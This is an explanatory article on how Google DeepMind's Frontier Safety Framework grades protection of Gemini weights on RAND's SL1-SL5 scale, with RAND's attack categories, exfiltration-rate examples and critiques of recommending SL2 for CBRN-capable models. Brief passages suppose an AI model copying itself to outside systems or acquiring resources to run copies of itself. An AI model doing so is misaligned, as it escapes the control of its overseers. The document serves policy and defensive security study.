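# Recommended Security Levels for Gemini Model Weights in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

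## Why model weights are protected and how RAND grades the protection

The Frontier Safety Framework is Google DeepMind's published policy for severe risks from its most capable AI models, the Gemini family. Since 2025 the framework has recommended how strongly Google should protect a model's weights from theft once the model reaches a dangerous capability. It grades that protection on a scale from the RAND Corporation, an American non-profit research organisation.

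Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. A large language model is stored as a very large file of weights and a much smaller description of its architecture, which specifies how a computer combines the weights with a user's text to produce a reply. Anyone with both and suitable computers can run the model or train it further. Security specialists call the unauthorised copying of weights out of the developer's systems "exfiltration".

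### What a stolen copy does to the safeguards

A developer that keeps its weights private can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor what customers ask of it, and ban people who misuse it. Monitoring and bans work because every request passes through the developer's servers, so they don't affect a thief who runs the model elsewhere. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, made the same point about models with published weights. Users can run them on a local machine or rented hardware, which makes misuse harder to monitor.

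Refusal training fails in another way, because it is part of the weights and a thief who copies them can remove it with further training. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes how an adversary could strip out the safeguards and redistribute an unconstrained version at scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares the risks of stolen weights to those of openly released ones, but potentially without any of the mitigations, since thieves face none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressures that push companies towards safe deployment.

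A developer also cannot recall a leaked model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the source of Google's scale, found that one, and arguably two, models that were then among the most capable in existence had already leaked. It cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

The weights are also the product of nearly everything a developer has spent. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival needs computing power, data and methods to rebuild such weights, but to abuse a stolen copy it needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of the architecture, which it may be able to infer from the structure of the weights. RAND put the cost of running a model in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). The size of the weights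 helps the defender. Frontier models already took up terabytes in 2024, and transferring that much data is slow and conspicuous, whereas an engineer can memorise an architecture and leave with it.

Companies have a commercial reason to guard an asset this valuable. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that this reason is too weak. He says that a company bears only a fraction of the harm that a compromise of its systems could do, and that it puts itself at a disadvantage if it spends heavily on security when its competitors do not.

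Google DeepMind's framework, which dates from May 2024 and reached version 3.1 in April 2026, bases protection on what a model can do. It defines critical capability levels (CCLs), at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm, for example by substantially helping someone to cause a mass-casualty event. Each CCL has a lower alert threshold that triggers closer assessment and a response plan. Deployment mitigations, such as refusal training and monitoring, limit harmful use of a model in service, while security mitigations prevent theft or unauthorised modification of the weights. Someone who steals the weights escapes the deployment mitigations, so only the security mitigations can keep a dangerous model from a capable attacker. In 2025 Google began to recommend a RAND security level for each CCL, and in April 2026 it introduced its own level, Security Level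 2+, which uses RAND's second level as the baseline.

### RAND's attackers and levels

Nevo and five co-authors published *Securing AI Model Weights* in May 2024. They interviewed 32 experts, among them eight senior security staff from frontier AI companies and six national security officials, and compiled a list of 38 attack vectors, that is, ways of getting at the weights or a step closer to them. Most of the 38 have a record of use against real targets. They fall into nine categories:

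- running unauthorised code on the developer's machines
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system itself, for instance by breaking its encryption
- bypassing the main defences, for instance through a forgotten and less secure copy
- AI-specific attacks, such as imitating a model by training another on its answers
- unusual access to data or networks, such as reading a computer's electromagnetic emissions
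- physical access, from a planted USB device to an armed break-in
- supply chain attacks through vendors and outside software
- human intelligence: bribery, extortion, or placing an agent among the job candidates

RAND then sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to their money, staff, skill, infrastructure and any existing access. Each class includes the abilities of the classes below it. Experts rated from 1 to 5 how feasible each attack vector was for a single operation of each class against an average technology company with only ordinary protections. RAND used these scores to place each countermeasure in the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the relevant vector, then adjusted the result in further rounds with the experts. Eight vectors scored above 1 only for OC4 or OC5, so a company that plans only against criminals may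 never have considered them.

Each of the five security levels, SL1 to SL5, answers to one class of attacker.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | RAND's examples | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers making wholly untargeted attacks | Likely thwart amateur attempts |
| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunists | Individual professional hackers; capable groups when the target is a low priority | Likely thwart most opportunistic efforts of moderate effort |
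| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Likely thwart such syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | OC4: leading cyber-capable institutions in their standard operations | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies, which can mount such operations more than 100 times a year | Likely thwart most standard operations |
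| SL5 | OC5: the same institutions in their top-priority operations | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first | Plausibly thwart most top-priority operations |

RAND's OC3 category groups disgruntled employees with crime syndicates because robust defence against either costs about the same. The measures only partly overlap, so the SL3 benchmark includes both sets. A company at SL2 therefore does not claim to stop its own staff from stealing the weights.

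RAND is also less confident about the top of its scale. It says an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop its attackers, whereas systems at the lower levels "likely" do. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an OC5 operation as comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet protect a model connected to the internet against attackers of this kind, and that developing the missing measures might take about five years.

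RAND left companies and governments to decide which level on the scale each model needs. They would have to weigh the model's capabilities, the threat to national security, and whether others could obtain similar capabilities elsewhere. In its framework, Google recommends levels for Gemini.

### From SL2 to SL4

RAND also wrote a security benchmark, a list of concrete measures, for each level. The lists are cumulative, so an SL3 system also has everything in SL1 and SL2.

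SL2 consists mostly of good industry practice, applied without gaps. The weights stay on servers and off laptops, under 256-bit encryption, and a dedicated system manages the encryption keys. Employees can access the weights only from the internal network or through an encrypted tunnel into it. They identify themselves with a physical security key, and must do so again if more than a short period (RAND suggests 60 seconds) has passed since the last check. A log that nobody can edit records each access. An accredited outside firm must try to break in before the company may consider the system secure.

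At SL2, the whole relevant development team still has access to the weights, and researchers may copy them to other internal servers if the company blocks improper copies or regularly searches for them. The threat model excludes insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at this level. Nevo later objected to Google's choice of SL2 for a model that could help cause mass casualties, because SL2 does not address insiders.

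At SL3 the defender must assume an attacker with unexpected access, such as an employee or someone who has a zero-day (a software flaw unknown to the vendor). The main change is that even authorised staff can no longer read the weights directly, because anyone who can read them can copy them. RAND suggests several ways for researchers to keep working. They can use interfaces that the security team has certified as hard to abuse, such as one that accepts text and returns only the model's output. They can also run any code on a server that lets out very little data, or work freely on an isolated network in a room where no storage device may enter or leave.

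In one of RAND's examples, a server can send out only 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year, so stealing a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years. RAND advises defenders to assume an effective size at least ten times smaller, because a thief can store each weight in four bits and still have a decent model, and even part of a model may be dangerous enough. At a tenth of the size, the theft would still take more than 28 years. Another example has looser limits, with up to 50 accounts that can each send out one gigabyte a month. An attacker who controlled all 50 could remove the whole terabyte in 20 months, or a tenth of it in two.

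The number of people with access therefore matters as much as the rate, and SL3 limits it. At most 100 people may have the rate-limited access, 50 may use the isolated network, and 20 may make copies. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

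SL3 adds background checks for all employees to guard against insiders, and renewed screening every six months for those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. The company must also train staff to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40 per cent of cases where an employee was convicted of exfiltration, people had noticed something concerning before the arrest. Two people must approve any change to sensitive code. The company must also maintain two independent layers of security, each able to hold if the other fails completely.

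SL4 relies more on hardware and less on software, because a state attacker may have many zero-days at once. The weights are kept on systems physically separated from the outside world, and hardware such as limited-bandwidth cables caps all outgoing data. RAND's example of a cap is 5 per cent of the weights' size per year across all connections combined, whereas the SL3 limit covers only some interfaces. Requests pass through simple special-purpose chips that cannot run arbitrary code. Confidential computing protects the weights while the model runs by decrypting data only inside a secured part of the processor. The experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was important, but in 2024 the versions available for AI chips were immature and did not withstand physical attack.

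SL4 also bars everyone from bringing a phone or laptop near the machines, and neither one person nor two together can access them without further approval. It requires four independent layers of security instead of two, and a security team of about 100, at least ten of whom have first-hand experience of state-level operations. The team can veto decisions about products and the working environment. RAND suspected that a standard cloud service could not meet the isolation requirements.

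The experts largely agreed on the contents of SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3. They disagreed about the fundamentals of SL4 and SL5. Some believed the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. SL2 therefore has a fairly settled meaning among practitioners, much more so than SL4.

### A level's goal and its benchmark

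Each RAND level has a goal and a benchmark, and a company can claim one without the other. The goal specifies which attackers the system should stop, and the benchmark lists the measures that RAND estimates are the minimum for meeting it. RAND calls its benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and wants them to inform a security team's decisions without replacing them. A company might meet the SL3 goal with measures of its own. It might also install everything on the SL3 list and still have its weights stolen, because an attacker needs only one badly protected copy, and defenses against software attacks don't stop a bribed employee.

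When a benchmark refers to an official standard, RAND means the standard's security measures, not certification. SL3, for example, includes the measures in NIST SP 800-171, the US rules for contractors who handle sensitive but unclassified government information. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) cites RAND's references to established standards in its own advice on protecting unreleased weights.

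The distinction affects what an outsider can verify. If a company claims to have implemented the SL3 benchmark, an auditor can check each measure on the list. A company that claims only to meet the SL3 goal needs other evidence, such as a test in which a skilled outside team plays the part of a crime syndicate or a dishonest employee. RAND recommended such tests in 2024 as one of eight urgent priorities for frontier AI companies. Others were to centralise all copies of the weights, cut the number of people with access, harden the interfaces and set up insider threat programmes. RAND thought most of the eight were feasible within about a year and found that the companies had not yet implemented them comprehensively. Several of them belong to the SL3 benchmark, so the leading developers do not seem to have fully met it by mid-2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still described security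 as uneven across the industry, with some developers committed to protecting weights against crime syndicates and insiders and others having made no public commitment.

### One stolen credential at SL2 and at SL3

Suppose an attacker lures a researcher at an AI company to a fake login page and obtains her password. At SL1, the attacker may also get past the company's second check, which is usually a text message or an authentication app. RAND found criminals renting out a phishing service, for $400 a month, that bypasses such checks. At SL2, the attempt fails because the attacker does not have her hardware key and the key does not work on a fake page.

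A more patient attacker goes after her computer. RAND cites the breach of LastPass, a password manager, in which intruders exploited an old flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, recorded what he typed and used his password to reach sensitive material. An intruder who controls our researcher's work laptop can wait until she has used her key and then act in her name. If she belongs to the development team, SL2 allows her direct access to the weights, so the intruder has it too. He copies them to another internal server and begins to move them out. The log records every step, but the SL2 benchmark requires only that someone can review the log, not continuous monitoring. A routine search for stray copies may find his, though perhaps after he has moved the weights out.

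At SL3, the same laptop gives the intruder much less access. The researcher may not be among the 100 people with flexible access. If she is, the interface either prevents him from copying the weights or sets a monthly limit so low that a full copy would take decades. He needs several people's approval to make a full copy, and a second person's approval for any code that would loosen the interface's restrictions. Automated systems and human reviewers look for unusual traffic. He may also set off an alarm by opening a honeypot, a fake copy of the weights left as bait, though many of RAND's experts considered this measure useless. RAND designed its insider measures for this kind of intruder too, because an attacker using an employee's machine appears to be the employee.

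He can still look for a flaw in the interface, in which case the second security layer has to stop him. He can also take over a colleague's laptop and use both laptops to propose and approve a malicious change to the interface code overnight. To prevent this, SL4 requires a delay of at least 24 hours before such a change can go through, so that other people have time to see and block it.

### Later work on the scale

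In March 2026, the SL5 Task Force completed version 0.1 of a draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, for RAND's top security level, SL5. The task force is a non-profit founded in March 2025 that brings together security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. The draft's acknowledgements include Vijay Bolina and Phil Venables, former chief information security officers of Google DeepMind and Google Cloud respectively, whom RAND also thanked for their contributions in 2024. The task force does not expect companies to operate at SL5 today, but it wants them to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to that level within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on preparations that take years, such as those involving buildings, chips and staff vetting.

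The draft confines all work on protected models to a network with no outside connection. Within it, "weight enclaves" hold the weights. Each enclave occupies a single facility, runs only code that has been tested and cryptographically signed, and has a physical limit on outgoing bandwidth that should prevent exfiltration even if every other measure fails. Larger transfers must use encrypted physical media. This rule could make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites, which the draft lists as an open question, along with whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. Current hardware also falls short, because the memory isolation in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a separate processor and commercial designs do not account for physical attacks.

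The draft aims to protect the integrity and availability of the models as well as their secrecy. It also counts a misaligned AI model that tries to copy itself to outside systems as an insider threat, though version 0.1 contains no measures specific to that case.

In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, published in July, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend RAND's scale to the techniques and design know-how that make models better. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given performance in language models about every eight months, so a thief who obtained them could save years of work. A company cannot keep them in one guarded place, as it can its weights, because they are spread across code, documents, chat messages and employees' memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen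 can be enough to pass one on. An output limit cannot prevent this, even if it is strict enough to hold back a terabyte for decades.

The main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means that fewer people know a complete technique and fewer systems contain it. The report identifies 44 attack vectors and defines five insight security levels against the same five classes of attacker. Each level assumes that the weights are already suitably protected and adds further measures, partly because the weights can reveal how the developer built the model. A company may still aim for different levels for the two assets, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights, if it thinks the weights are the more likely target.

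## May 2024: five security tiers with no capability levels attached

Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* came out on 17 May 2024, before RAND's final report. It set out its own scale of five security tiers, numbered 0 to 4, and gave a rough RAND equivalent for each of the top four. It also defined seven critical capability levels but did not specify which security tier a model would need at any of them.

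### The five tiers

Tier 0, "status quo", consists of industry-standard controls. Google's examples are multi-factor authentication, basic access control, secure software development standards and red-team tests, in which testers act as attackers.

Tier 1, "controlled access", limits who can reach the raw weights of the most valuable models. Google would separate models in development from those that serve customers, lock down stored models and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), and harden its machine learning platforms and tools. It would also clean up its access lists and give each model an unforgeable lineage, so that staff can trace how it was made. For the lineage, Google chose "Build L3" of SLSA, a security standard for software supply chains. This L3 is unrelated to RAND's third level.

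At tier 2, "lockdown of unilateral access", Google would change its tools so that only the core research team, and others with a business need, could reach raw weights on their own. Tier 3, "high-trust developer environments", would require those people to open models from hardened, tamper-resistant workstations with enhanced logging. This would protect against theft by the developers themselves and by outsiders who take over their accounts.

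Tier 4, "advanced protection", generally removes human access to the weights, even for several people acting together. Models would train and run on dedicated hardware, using TPUs (Google's own AI chips) that support confidential computing. Google also specified a minimal "trusted computing base", the hardware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. Keeping it small gives attackers fewer places to look for a flaw.

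Suppose again that an intruder controls a researcher's work laptop. At tier 1, he can reach the weights if she has access to them. At tier 2, he can reach them alone only if she is on the core team or has an exception. At tier 3, he has to compromise a hardened workstation instead. At tier 4, her account should not give access to the weights, so he needs a flaw in the platform or the chips.

### What the RAND equivalents mean

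Google put tier 1 at approximately RAND L3, tier 2 at L3 to L4, tier 3 at L4 and tier 4 at L5. It gave no equivalent for tier 0. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), a plain-text copy in an archive of AI policy documents, has "L3.5" for tier 1, but the 5 is a footnote mark that lost its formatting.

The footnote leads to a 2023 interim RAND report by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and three colleagues, which the trade publication Fierce Network dates to October. Google's "L" numbers therefore come from an earlier edition of the scale, while the levels it recommended in 2025 come from the final one.

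*Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (Metta, Chang and colleagues, 2024) summarised a working version of the report shortly before the final one appeared. It matches the final report at least in outline, since both have five levels and the fifth is meant to defend against attacks by the most cyber-capable states. In the working version, a company at the fifth level would allow access to its weights only from inside a secure government-style facility, store them on a network with no outside connection, and vet every hardware component that handles them.

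RAND revised the work before publishing the final report. The final report has 38 distinct attack vectors, while VentureBeat's article on the interim report, *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, gives 40. RAND also became more cautious about SL5, the highest level. In the working version, an SL5 system "can likely thwart" most top-priority state attacks, but in the final report it can only plausibly do so. Metta and colleagues do not define levels 1 to 4, so their account does not show whether RAND moved the boundaries between them.

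Google's measures can also be set against the final report directly. They line up only in part.

| Google's tier | RAND level Google printed | Where similar measures appear in RAND's final report |
|---|---|---|
| 0: status quo | None | Multi-factor authentication and access control at SL1; secure development standards and outside testing at SL2 |
| 1: controlled access | About L3 | Centralised, restricted storage of weights at SL3 |
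| 2: lockdown of unilateral access | About L3 to L4 | Approval by several people for sensitive access at SL3 |
| 3: high-trust developer environments | About L4 | Devices with few openings for attack at SL4 |
| 4: advanced protection | About L5 | Copy-resistant interfaces in place of direct access at SL3; confidential computing at SL4 |

The bottom row fits Google's conversion least well. At SL3 in RAND's final benchmark, authorised staff already work through interfaces that make copying hard. In Google's scale, some developers keep unilateral access to raw weights up to and including tier 3, which Google equated with L4. Tier 4 includes neither the isolated network nor the secure facility that Metta and colleagues describe for the top level. Judged against the final report, Google's equivalents seem to overstate the security of its tiers from tier 2 upwards.

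This comparison is limited because Google wrote "approximately", gave only a line or two of measures per tier, and may have been matching the attackers each level should stop rather than RAND's lists. Google was also familiar with RAND's work. Vijay Bolina, whom RAND thanked in its final report, appears in the framework's acknowledgements.

The conversion matters because in 2025 Google recommended SL2 for capabilities that people could misuse to cause severe harm. If RAND's third level meant roughly the same in both editions, SL2 is below tier 1, the lowest 2024 tier that went beyond the status quo. The difference would be large, because SL3, unlike SL2, is meant to protect against crime syndicates and insiders.

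Tier 1 also appears stricter than SL2 on access to the weights. It restricts access to the most valuable models, while SL2 lets the whole relevant development team reach them. SL2 is more demanding, or at least more explicit, on other matters. It includes hardware security keys, guarded data centres and mandatory outside reviews, and Google listed nothing like these under tier 1. SL2 is therefore probably less ambitious than tier 1, but a company that moved from tier 1 to the full SL2 benchmark might still have to add protections.

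### Seven capability levels and no mapping

The capabilities in version 1.0 fall into four areas: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. A model would reach a CCL if it could do one of the following:

- acquire resources by itself and use them to run further copies of itself on rented hardware
- significantly help a non-expert to develop known biological threats
- significantly help an expert to develop new biological threats that could cause a very severe incident
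- fully automate opportunistic cyberattacks on poorly defended organisations
- enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated attacks, such as those that disrupt critical national infrastructure
- significantly accelerate AI research, for instance by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress at a leading laboratory
- fully automate AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour

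Theft would matter for all seven CCLs, and Google's reasoning about the last one shows why. Google wrote that anyone with such a model and enough computing power could quickly reach capabilities beyond those in the other CCLs. A thief with a large data centre could therefore do so. Google nevertheless assigned no security tier to this or any other capability. It numbered most of its CCLs "level 1", but that number does not refer to a security tier.

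Google intended to match each CCL to a security tier and a deployment level in future work, as it came to understand the risks and the settings in which it would deploy its models. It wanted the mapping to balance reducing risk against access and innovation. It described the whole framework as exploratory and aimed to implement it by early 2025, which it expected to be well before the risks materialised.

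The gap is hard to reconcile with "Responsible Capability Scaling", the approach that Google said informed the framework. One of the core components Google listed for that approach is preparing mitigation plans in advance for when a model attains a dangerous capability. Version 1.0 included the capabilities and a range of possible protections, but no such plan.

Google did link one security tier to its separate scale for deployment mitigations. Level 2 of that scale includes some protection against improper internal use of a dangerous capability, for which Google listed monitoring and logging of large internal deployments, together with "Security Level 2". This almost certainly means Google's own tier 2, the lockdown of unilateral access, and not RAND's SL2. But Google had not assigned deployment levels to capabilities either, so the link did not establish when tier 2 would apply.

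Metta and colleagues recount that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, had already set a security requirement for models at "ASL-3", its level for models that could significantly increase the destructive power of someone who stole them. Before Anthropic trained such a model and stored its weights, its security had to be good enough that non-state attackers were unlikely to steal them and states could do so only at significant expense. Metta and colleagues wanted companies to name a RAND level as well. In their imagined example, a company must reach Security Level 4 before it approves any training run that could plausibly produce an ASL-3 model, and it has learned from a recent red-team exercise which attack vectors it still has to block. Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's framework did not specify which security level a Gemini model would need at a given capability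 level.

### The promise to put models on hold

Because the framework did not match security tiers to capability levels, its main safeguard against leaving a dangerous model poorly protected was a statement about what Google would do if its security fell behind.

Google planned to test its models whenever "effective compute" had grown sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning. Effective compute is a single measure that combines model size, data, computing power and algorithmic improvements. Google roughly estimated that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. It planned to set the pass mark for these tests, called early warning evaluations, low enough that a model would pass at least one testing interval before it reached a CCL. If a model passed, Google would draw up a response plan.

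If the right mitigations were not ready at that point, Google DeepMind wrote, it "would put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols". It aimed to have appropriate security mitigations in place before a model reached a CCL, and appropriate deployment mitigations in place before it deployed a model with such capabilities. Security mitigations are needed earlier because a thief can take a model that Google has never released.

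The statement is a weaker commitment to pause than it may first appear. The word "or" gives Google an alternative to pausing, and Google's own example of an additional protocol is a more precise set of early warning evaluations. If a model triggered a warning on the first set, but a better set then indicated that the CCL was still some way off, Google could continue development without pausing or strengthening security. That might be reasonable if the first tests were crude.

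The word "appropriate" is a bigger problem because Google had not matched tiers to capabilities. Outsiders could not establish that Google's security was inadequate for a given model, so they could not tell whether the condition for a hold had been met.

A company that waits for a warning before choosing a security tier has perhaps a few months to build it, but RAND expected the strongest protections to take years. To reach a high tier in time, Google would have had to start long before the warning or else rely on the hold. Nevo told VentureBeat, in an interview about the interim report, that models could plausibly have significant national security importance within two years.

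### What early readers objected to

In *On DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy, considered which tier would suit Gemini 1.5 Pro, then a current model. He called tier 0 "utterly bonkers", although he thought the major laboratories were in fact there. He considered tier 1 inadequate but better than he had reason to expect, and he would have accepted tier 2 for the time being if Google prepared to move to a higher tier. He saw little point in one company adopting tier 3 while others with similar models stayed at tier 0, since a thief could target the least protected company. He thought tier 4 was more than the models of 2024 needed.

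He also thought the capability thresholds were very high, and said several of them described a five-alarm fire. He then sketched the kind of mapping from capabilities to security tiers that Google had left out. As capabilities rose, he wanted tiers 2 to 3, then tier 4 with no deployment at all. In the most extreme case, he would delete the weights unless the developer had built the model deliberately and understood it far better than anyone does now. He wrote, "We have mitigation levels, but we have no mitigation plans," and could not tell what Google itself would do.

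Mowshowitz read the hold statement as a promise to halt development and deployment until the mitigations were ready, which is more than Google wrote. The wording of the hold better fits the more sceptical reading of Zach Stein-Perlman, another early reviewer, who observed that the word "commit" does not appear in the document. Mowshowitz repeated this observation and agreed with Stein-Perlman that the framework was weak and unambitious.

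Readers also objected that the tiers are mostly about developers' access to the weights, and that some people keep unilateral access until the top tier. The objection is fair, though limiting access is useful. Google's table barely covers several of RAND's nine categories of attack, including physical break-ins and the recruitment of staff by bribery or extortion. Google also listed no limit on how much data can leave its systems.

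In version 2.0, released in February 2025, Google recommended a RAND security level for each CCL, which resolved the complaint about the missing mapping. The change also partly addressed the complaint about narrowness, because RAND's levels also cover offices, suppliers, incident response and outside testing. Unilateral access remained a problem wherever Google chose SL2. Google still offered only recommendations, although critics had asked for commitments.

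## 2025: a recommended RAND level for each dangerous capability

On 4 February 2025, Google DeepMind published version 2.0 of the framework, which replaced its own five tiers with a recommended level from RAND's final report for each critical capability. Version 3.0, published on 22 September, reworded every definition and added harmful manipulation to the list of capabilities, but kept all the existing levels. Each level is Google's view of the minimum security that the whole AI industry should apply to a model with that capability.

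| Capability | Threshold in version 2.0 (February) | Threshold in version 3.0 (September) | Recommended level |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Significantly assists a low-resourced actor, who becomes much more able to cause a mass casualty event | Gives low- to medium-resourced actors uplift that results in additional expected harm at severe scale | SL2 |
| Cyber: automated attacks | Drastically cuts the cost of complete attacks on poorly defended organisations | No separate level | SL2 (February only) |
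| Cyber: high-impact attacks | Cuts the cost of such attacks at least tenfold, compared with 2024 AI tools | Gives enough uplift for additional expected harm at severe scale | SL2 |
| Harmful manipulation | None | Systematically and substantially changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, with additional expected harm at severe scale | SL2 (September only) |
| Acceleration of AI research | Has substantially sped up AI progress, or could, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | Has substantially sped up AI progress from historical rates | SL3 |
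| Full automation of AI research | Can automate the whole AI research and development pipeline at a competitive cost | Can automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same total cost | SL4 |

"Uplift" is the help a model gives beyond what someone could do without generative AI. Google did not put a number on "severe scale".

Other developers also tie security to capability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, notes in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers commit in each policy it studied to protecting more worrying models against more sophisticated thieves. Google's ranking is less simple, because a model that could help kill a great many people gets SL2 while one that automates AI research gets SL4. Google also considered who would be able to steal each model, what society could do after a theft and how much the protection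 would slow its own work. *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of version 2.0, called this approach proportionate and said it balanced reducing risk against fostering access and innovation.

### How the definitions changed

For CBRN, Google widened its concern from low-resourced actors to low- and medium-resourced ones, and also made the threshold harder to reach. In February, Google DeepMind called its thresholds conservative and said it was unclear how far they would translate into real harm. In September, Google limited the CBRN threshold to models it expected to add harm at severe scale. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the most rigorous governance and mitigation. A model at the new threshold is therefore probably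 more dangerous than one that had just reached the old threshold, yet Google still recommended SL2.

Google merged its two cyber thresholds into one and dropped the criterion of a tenfold cost reduction. A model that can only automate cheap attacks on poorly defended organisations now meets the merged threshold only if those attacks together cause severe harm.

In 2024, Google's example of the threshold for accelerating AI research was a tripling of the pace of algorithmic progress. In February 2025 the example was a doubling of AI progress, and in September Google replaced the figure with "substantially", which leaves the judgement to the company. At the historical pace that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give, the computing power needed for a task halves every eight months, falling to about 35 per cent after a year. At twice that pace, it falls to 12.5 per cent. Google never said that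 it would measure AI progress this way, but an outsider could at least have tried the calculation with "2x".

September's change of tense may matter more, as it narrowed the February threshold from a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development to one that "has been used" to do so. A thief could take a model capable of speeding up research in the months before its effect becomes measurable. Google's alert threshold should give earlier warning, but Google DeepMind said it might base this threshold too on information about its own progress in speeding up research, rather than on test scores.

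The September automation threshold is ambiguous. If "any team" means every team, the threshold is close to February's. If one team is enough, a model could reach it much sooner.

### The measures Google listed for each level

In both versions, Google adopted RAND's goals and principles for each level and not RAND's lists of concrete measures. In footnotes to version 3.0, it did describe what each level "may include":

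- SL2: access management, authentication, physical security, protection of employees' devices, secure storage of models, management of software flaws, and detection of and response to suspicious activity
- SL3: measures in line with SL2, plus others that prevent unilateral access, harden infrastructure and prevent data exfiltration
- SL4: measures in line with SL2 and SL3, plus isolation of the weights, stronger data-centre security, further hardening and as few openings for attack as possible

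These descriptions are much shorter than RAND's and contain no quantities, so an auditor could not use them to decide whether an output limit was strict enough or whether too many people had access. Google mentioned preventing unilateral access only from SL3 upwards. A model that could help terrorists build a biological weapon could therefore meet Google's description of SL2 even if some employees could access the weights on their own.

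### CBRN: the thief and the user may be different people

Google DeepMind concedes that a leak of the weights could be highly damaging, because defences against some CBRN threats are hard to build. It still recommends SL2, arguing that the people who would gain most from the model, those with low to medium resources, are unlikely to pose a theft threat at the level of OC3, RAND's class of crime syndicates and insiders.

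This argument is reasonable for a group that has to steal the model on its own. A small extremist cell without skilled hackers would probably fail to get past SL2 security. A state could succeed, but its weapons scientists would learn less from the model than the cell would, because they already know more.

The argument is weaker for people whose access does not depend on their resources. An employee with a grudge or extremist sympathies may have little money and no hacking skill, and still be able to access the weights. SL2 does not cover insiders, as Nevo objected, and Google did not mention them in its reasoning for CBRN. The widening to medium-resourced actors is also a problem, because RAND includes well-resourced terrorist organisations in OC3 and Google did not say where "medium" ends. Google had also dropped its 2024 threshold for models that help experts to develop new biological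 threats. The argument for SL2 would have been weaker for that threshold, because experts are more likely to have a capable organisation behind them.

A larger problem is that the thief may not be the one who uses the model. A crime syndicate could sell the weights, an employee could post them online, or a second thief could take a copy that a state had stolen. A group that could never have broken into Google would then need only the file and rented computers to run the model. The 2023 leak of Meta's model is a precedent.

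### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that a model has reached the CBRN threshold and that it will matter for two years, after which better defences or newer models make it unimportant. Over those two years, the chance that someone steals the weights is 20 per cent at SL2 and 5 per cent at SL3. If stolen weights reach a group that is willing to use them, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths, which is equivalent to a 1 per cent chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people. All these numbers are invented. The remaining unknown is the chance that a theft leads to such a group, or the chance of onward spread:

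expected deaths = chance of theft × chance of spread × 1,000

| Chance of spread after a theft | Expected deaths at SL2 | Expected deaths at SL3 | Deaths that SL3 averts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| 50% | 100 | 25 | 75 |

The top row shows Google's argument in its purest form. SL3 averts no deaths if thieves never pass the weights on and never use them for a CBRN attack themselves. In every other row, SL3 removes three-quarters of the risk, but the number of lives it saves varies fiftyfold.

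Whether SL3 is worth having then depends on its cost. Suppose it costs $100 million more than SL2 over the two years, including the time researchers lose, and society would pay $10 million to avert one death. SL3 would have to avert ten deaths to be worth the cost, which it does once the chance of spread passes about 7 per cent. Google would pay the $100 million, but most of the people who died would be outside the company, which is the mismatch Nevo described.

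RAND noted that a successful theft becomes more likely if many operations are expected. Twenty independent attempts that each have a 1 per cent chance of success give an 18 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. A 20 per cent chance of theft may therefore be realistic even for a company with Google's experience.

The benefit of SL3 also depends on who the thief is. RAND did not design SL3 to stop states, so if only states could steal the model, SL3 might lower the chance of theft only from 20 per cent to 18. It would then avert ten deaths only if half of all thefts led to spread, but a state that has stolen a valuable model has good reason to keep it secret. SL3 helps most against thieves, such as crime syndicates and disgruntled employees, who can beat SL2 but not SL3 and who would sell or publish the model.

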